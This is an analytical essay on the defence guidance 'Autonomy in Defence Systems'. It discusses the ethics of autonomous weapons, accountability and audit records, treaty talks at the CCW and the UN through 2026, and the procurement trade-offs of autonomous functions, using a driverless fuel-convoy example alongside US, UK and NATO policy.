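The guidance's ethics chapter expresses less confidence than its legal chapter. Kuptel and Williams write there that determining responsibility for a malfunction "will be more difficult with autonomous systems" than with traditional ones, and they want policy to state what the designer, commander and operator are each responsible for. An army could, for example, make a named officer responsible for resolving every trial failure before a system is released. The army could then treat neglect of that duty as a disciplinary offence without having to prove a war crime.

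One of the closing principles in "Autonomy in Defence Systems" is that commanders remain responsible for the machines as well as the people under their command. Kuptel and Williams expect this to set a "natural limit" on autonomy, presumably because commanders won't want to answer for machines they can't control. The limit will be weak if commanders learn that they rarely face consequences when a machine fails.

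### May a machine decide to kill?

Kuptel and Williams report the view that letting a machine target people is a misuse of it, even when it works perfectly. They give three arguments for this view:

- Killing in war is partly justified by self-defence, but a machine has no right to life and so no right to defend itself.
- Combatants may kill as agents of their state, whereas a machine is only an agent of the people who control it.
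- Human dignity requires that only a human may intentionally kill a human.

The argument from self-defence is weak, because a rifle has no right to life either, and people judge the soldier who fires it. The argument about agency may even work against its supporters, because if the machine acts for its controllers and they act for the state, then the machine also acts for the state.

Dignity is the serious objection, because it concerns what the victim is owed and better technology wouldn't remove it. Kuptel and Williams reply only that it may be possible to link the machine's "decisions" to operators or commanders. Mayer, in the NATO volume, gives the supporters' case more fully. They argue that people choose the area and program the criteria, so the weapon never really decides.

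The disagreement is over whether choosing a category of target counts as deciding to kill, or whether someone must consider the particular person who will die. On the second view, a weapon that searches by category takes the decision away from humans. But an artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider individuals either, so much of ordinary warfare would also be wrong under this stricter requirement. Supporters of the dignity objection need to explain why killing with such a weapon is worse than killing with artillery.

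Kuptel and Williams also mention moral arguments in favour, namely that machines might identify targets more accurately than soldiers and would not kill civilians out of fear or anger. They present this as a possibility, not a finding.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" states firmly that humans must keep control of decisions about collateral damage, meaning civilian harm that an attacker foresees but doesn't intend, until machines can reliably judge when such harm is permissible. In 2014 it described this ability as "far outside the bounds of current technology". Its objection is about competence, unlike an objection based on dignity, which would apply even to a perfectly reliable machine.

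Kuptel and Williams acknowledge some people's ethical reservation that machines that decide to kill are incompatible with "the dictates of public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens clause, a provision in treaties on the law of war that protects people in cases the treaties don't cover. Campaigners therefore argue that public conscience is also a legal matter, but the guidance doesn't discuss this argument.

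### Built-in limits and records

Unlike a soldier, a machine can't refuse an illegal order. Kuptel and Williams therefore advise developers and users to consider constraints that prevent illegal use, and to require authorisation from a higher level for certain tasks. They also apply this to unarmed machines, since someone could send a self-driving lorry into a crowd. They want strict cyber security too, so that outsiders can't take control.

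Constraints can enforce simple rules, such as a ban on firing inside a marked area, but not proportionality, because whether harm is excessive depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Requiring a senior officer's authorisation is more useful in such cases, provided that the officer has time to think.

One of the four legal recommendations is that states consider building in auditing, verification and data retention to help show that they have complied with the law. In the case of the lorries, investigators would need the images that the weapon recorded, the software version, the target category and a record of any attempt to cancel the attack in order to tell a faulty program from a careless instruction.

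A weapon that explodes on its target destroys its own records unless it has already transmitted them, and an enemy may be jamming the link. The records also belong to the state under suspicion. Kuptel and Williams want personal data from these systems released only to authorised bodies. That protects privacy, but the drivers' families might never see the evidence they need.

### Where the treaty talks stand

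On state responsibility, Kuptel and Williams concluded that "there appears to be no need for adopting an autonomous systems-specific treaty". The bans and restrictions that campaigners want are a separate question, and could be worthwhile even if the rules on attribution are perfect.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" recommends that states cooperate by affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous systems and by developing a common understanding of how to use them lawfully. In 2019, the parties to the CCW affirmed that the law applies, in a set of eleven guiding principles.

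The common understanding has taken much longer. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) proposed a draft in 2024 that combined the positions of different states, and the group worked on it for two and a half years. The December 2025 version sets out elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open what form it would take. After the group agreed on its text in September 2026, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

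The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists seven countries that proposed opening negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

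*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, but Reuters also reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The talks are due to produce a result by 2028.

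An earlier draft that week would have had states specify and codify the existing law and develop further rules only "where appropriate". That draft was close to the guidance's advice on shared norms, but apparently states could not reach consensus even on this.

The countries behind the guidance have since taken different positions. Austria, which contributed to it, co-sponsored the call for negotiations. The United States, which jointly led one of its studies, resisted binding rules. A diplomat from Switzerland, which had led the legal study, chaired the conference and called the outcome a significant achievement.

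The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block it. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a vote in October 2026. Such resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the present framework. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and the main producers of these weapons would probably stay out.

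## Advice on developing, buying and operating systems with autonomous functions

A lawful system may still not be worth buying. Kuptel and Williams advise policymakers to accept claims about the benefits of autonomy only when they come with an analysis of trade-offs and risks. They think such an analysis is possible only for a particular system doing a particular task. They also criticize the existing literature for not separating the benefits of autonomy from those of removing the crew from the vehicle.

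### The eight benefits

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" lists eight benefits of autonomous functions, three of which concern the operator's work. Software takes over routine tasks, so the operator tires less, makes fewer mistakes and may be able to run several vehicles at once. The operator can give the machine a goal instead of detailed instructions. Software also processes information much faster than a person, which matters most when a target is about to move.

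Autonomous functions have three more benefits when a vehicle is far away or cut off. The vehicle can change its plan after losing its data link or a supporting unit. It needs fewer real-time commands, though it may need more data from other units and sensors. It can also do without a crew on board, which extends its reach and endurance.

The remaining two concern training. Operators need less skill for simpler tasks, and Kuptel and Williams expected that "system managers" might soon control swarms of drones without a trained pilot for each aircraft. Trainers can run a machine's own algorithms in a simulator and find flaws before an operation.

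Reach and endurance are benefits of unmanned vehicles rather than of autonomy, a distinction made in the same chapter. The simulator can copy the software exactly, but it can only approximate the enemy and the weather. The point about lost radio links looks sound. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drones Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, although operators had chosen the target groups.

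### A convoy loses its data link

Suppose an army sends eight driverless lorries carrying fuel to a forward base, while two supervisors at the depot monitor them by radio. Halfway there, the lorries lose the radio link to enemy jamming and reach a bridge covered in rubble. They could wait, turn back or take a detour through a village.

Kuptel and Williams consider the balance between human and machine control the most important trade-off, and give five factors for judging it:

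| Factor | In the convoy |
|---|---|
| Type of decision | Braking is simple, but choosing a road through a village puts bystanders at risk |
| Command relationship | Supervisors can normally veto a route, but not during jamming |
| Operating environment | The main road is nearly empty and the village is not |
| Risk of a wrong decision | Waiting may lose the fuel, and the detour may kill someone |
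| Military benefit | The base gets its fuel and no drivers are in danger |

A sensible rule might let the lorries brake, turn back or use a second road that staff approved before departure, but require a supervisor's consent to enter the village. But Kuptel and Williams don't say how to weigh the factors, so an army whose base was about to run out of fuel could reasonably decide otherwise.

The other trade-offs are about design:

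- **Optimality versus resilience.** Designers tune software for the situations they have modelled, and it may then cope badly with others. Lorries tuned for clear roads might be fastest on most days and helpless at the bridge.
- **Efficiency versus responsiveness.** Following a fixed plan takes little computing power, while planning a new route takes more. Kuptel and Williams give this only two sentences, and it overlaps with the previous trade-off.
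- **Centralisation versus distribution.** If each lorry picks its own detour, the convoy can carry on without the depot, but it may scatter. If a lead lorry decides for all eight, they stay together until the enemy disables it.

A civilian operator could reduce the danger by slowing the lorries. Armies often can't do this because delay may jeopardise the mission, according to another chapter of the 2015 NATO volume. The chapter predicted that the US Army would begin with driver assistance on long-haul routes that troops had secured, which mostly avoids the problem.

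### How much to automate

In the NATO volume's chapter on navigation, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez give a more exact method. Much like Proud's team, they divide a function into four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision, and give each stage its own level on Sheridan's scale.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" describes two safety nets against collisions for unmanned aircraft. The first looks well ahead. Its predictions are uncertain and produce many false alarms, so the software suggests one or more manoeuvres and the pilot decides. The second looks less than a minute ahead and acts by itself, because it has to work even if the link to the pilot is down. By the same reasoning, the lorries would brake automatically in an emergency, but the supervisors would decide on detours.

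Removing people from a system also raises the standard its equipment must meet. The target for automatic landings is a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) probability of catastrophe per landing. In one arrangement, the pilot decides at a height of 100 feet whether to continue, and the risk analysis assumes that this check cuts the risk tenfold. The automatic system therefore needs to achieve only one in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Without the pilot's check, it must achieve one in a billion by itself.

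The army could not rely on such a reduction for its convoy, because the enemy may jam the link just when the supervisors need to step in. The lorries would then have to stop unless the software is safe enough without supervision. Two people watching eight lorries would also probably catch fewer errors than a pilot landing one aircraft.

More autonomy is sometimes safer. American F-16 fighters have a system that overrides the pilot to avoid hitting the ground, and Theunissen and Suarez report that it made its first officially recorded save in November 2014. They conclude that navigation works best when it combines autonomy with human decisions. But they admit that designers often lack numerical standards for the tasks people perform, even for keeping a safe distance from other aircraft. Judging whether a village street is safe to drive through would be even harder to quantify.

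### The last human decision before a strike

With weapons, a buyer also needs to know when a person last has a say. Mark Roorda looks for this moment in NATO's targeting process, in another chapter of the volume. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as military supplies, and the force commander sets goals. Staff then go through six phases:

1. They analyse the commander's goals.
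2. They develop, check and rank targets.
3. They compare the available weapons and other means.
4. The commander assigns one of these to each target.
5. The assigned unit plans and carries out the mission.
6. Staff assess the result, which may change the goals.

Roorda is most interested in the decision after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. That decision comes after launch for a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, but at launch for a platform that searches for tanks by itself, even if the platform fires much later.

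Whoever makes this decision needs to know the situation and how it might change before the strike, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If doubts remain, the commander can shrink the search area, shorten the mission, choose another weapon or cancel.

Roorda concludes that people stay in control because they make this decision. "Control" seems too strong a word for the period after launch, when nobody can correct a mistake. But his argument supports Crootof's view that a weapon with limited abilities can be lawful in the right place. His approach also suggests asking a manufacturer how long the operator can still call the weapon back. In the convoy, the last human decision about the detour is the instruction somebody wrote before departure.

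He also notes that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they can't tell how it will respond, so an army might pay for abilities it never uses. Something similar may have happened with the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides on each attack.

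### Savings that nobody had shown

Kuptel and Williams deliberately leave cost savings off their list of benefits. They found very little rigorous analysis of whether autonomy saves money and recommend comparing the whole-life costs of each system with several baselines.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" does not keep to this caution. Two of the eight benefits it lists include cheaper training, and one of those two also includes manpower costs that may fall. Its ethics chapter states that autonomous systems might provide the same military capability for less money, and that this possibility is one reason why policymakers must consider using them widely. Yet the closing chapter reports that many recent deployments of unmanned systems unexpectedly needed staff to process data and to oversee and maintain the platforms.

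These statements are compatible, because a system can save on training and still cost more overall. In the convoy, two-person crews would require sixteen soldiers. A driverless version might need thirteen: four supervisors to cover two shifts, five technicians and a recovery team of four. On these invented figures, the army saves three posts but still has to pay for sensors and software.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the result of a cost comparison. The driverless convoy might cost less than eight crewed lorries but more than one crewed lorry leading seven driverless ones. Kuptel and Williams add that comparisons often define the task by what the crewed vehicle did. This could hide an advantage, such as driverless lorries' ability to drive all night.

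The Pentagon now emphasises a different measure. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the mission of a planned American headquarters for drone warfare, which includes "winning the cost exchange". This presumably means using cheap drones to destroy or exhaust something much more expensive. That is a reasonable aim in a long war, but it doesn't measure what the drones cost to run. A force could win every exchange and still spend more in total because it buys so many drones.

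### Operators, partners and bystanders

The human-factors chapter is hard to reconcile with the promise that operators can be less skilled. Kuptel and Williams recommend in that chapter that operators be trained in new skills. Theunissen and Suarez cite "loss of proficiency" as a known type of automation failure. A supervisor who rarely drives a lorry will have to take over in situations the software can't handle, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

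Kuptel and Williams also want designers to think about people who have never seen the machine, and who may speak another language or have different views about what machines should do. A bomb-disposal robot that looks like a toy may attract children, and an armed medical vehicle may frighten people in a disaster area. The name matters too, since "Predator" sounds more threatening than "Mercy". The advice is easy to follow, but an enemy could exploit a reassuring appearance.

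Trained users make mistakes too. Theunissen and Suarez describe a 1992 crash in which an Airbus crew thought they had entered an angle of descent but had entered a vertical speed, and the aircraft flew into a hill. At least six earlier incidents had involved the same confusion, but designers changed the controls only after the crash.

Autonomy can also reduce "situation awareness", which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Operators see less of a task they no longer perform, and the loss may grow when several teams of people and machines work together. If the depot hands the convoy over to supervisors at the base, each team may assume that the other is watching. Kuptel and Williams therefore recommend procedures for such handovers, so that each team knows what the others are doing and might do next. Handovers with a foreign partner would be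 easier if both sides used the common standard for human control discussed earlier.

"Autonomy in Defence Systems" also advises moving money from outdated equipment to the logistics and organisation that many unmanned vehicles need. It recommends that multinational bodies start early because they change more slowly than their members.

### Side effects

Some costs may fall outside the budget. Kuptel and Williams warn that:

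- governments may use force more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk
- enemies may attack civilians because destroying machines doesn't weaken a country's will to fight as dead soldiers do
- military personnel may lose skills, and value courage and honour less, as they move further from the fighting
- people who receive humanitarian aid may fear the machines that deliver it

They describe both as possibilities and offer no evidence for either. The first is plausible, but Roorda notes that it applies to almost anything that protects soldiers, including bulletproof vests. He thinks political safeguards on the use of force should address it. The second depends on the enemy's aims, since an enemy who mainly wants to stop the fuel gains nothing by attacking a town.

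Kuptel and Williams also see a benefit in states using force more readily. They think states might be more willing to stop a genocide if they could send mostly machines. Sending machines would also make unwise interventions easier, and a buyer can't choose in advance which kind a future government will undertake. Kuptel and Williams are right to recommend including these effects in a cost-benefit analysis, but an analyst could hardly quantify them.

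### Research and closing principles

Besides defence against an opponent's systems and cyber operations, Kuptel and Williams want more research on:

- new ways to use autonomous functions in operations
- effects on the character of war, including swarm tactics
- effects on command, as machines communicate directly with each other and the boundaries between levels of command blur

Defence against drones has since become a procurement priority too. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the Pentagon is trying to shorten the approval process for buying such defences.

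The closing principles cover three subjects besides the responsibility of commanders. Policymakers should judge systems by compliance and risk, taking into account the law, public and ethical views, and the danger to the mission. Developers should involve lawyers, ethicists and human factors specialists from the start. States should cooperate internationally and develop the technology openly, with publicly funded and published research.

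### What defence ministries require in late 2026

American policy is still based on Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, which replaced the one from 2012, has guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures and requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security, the appropriate level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. These considerations are close to the five factors, and official American practice is now to decide on human control case by case.

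Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the risks. Senior officials must review and approve some weapons, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet required this review. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. Having a review procedure is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined the trade-offs of a real weapon.

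In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The new version was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No announcement of it had come to light by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether such a short deadline allowed enough analysis and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Congress is also considering its own safeguards, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026).

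The main pressure on procurement is for speed. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, is partly a response to slow purchasing. Its planners want it to begin work by October 2027. British officials described a similar approach in a House of Lords hearing, recorded in the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). They set limits of five years for conventional platforms and three for software. A minister said the ministry would accept a product that was about 70% complete and improve it in service.

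Buying in stages lets an army correct mistakes sooner. But it makes whole-life costs harder to estimate, because much of the final system doesn't exist at the time of purchase. It also adds to the repeated testing and legal review that software updates require.

The advice on people has largely entered official plans. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's memo set a deadline of 4 December 2026 for directing the armed services on careers in robotics. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum on AI and common methods of testing. The British ministry was creating a head of profession for AI skills, though officials conceded that it might pay half or less of what private firms offered. Oversight is short of staff too. In February 2026 the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*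 (Oliverio, 2026).

A published NATO plan for autonomous systems covers much of the same ground as the guidance. It aims for regular exercises, public trust and systems that work together across the alliance. Members are to apply six principles, among them lawfulness, reliability and "governability". However, one of the plan's goals is still a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, and the published text sets no deadlines.

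Later policy has followed the call for openness less closely. NATO gives its members a forum to exchange good practice, but NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex and emphasises protecting American technology from rivals. Neither text advises buyers to compare whole-life costs with several baselines, or to consider whether the systems will make governments more willing to use force or enemies more likely to attack civilians.
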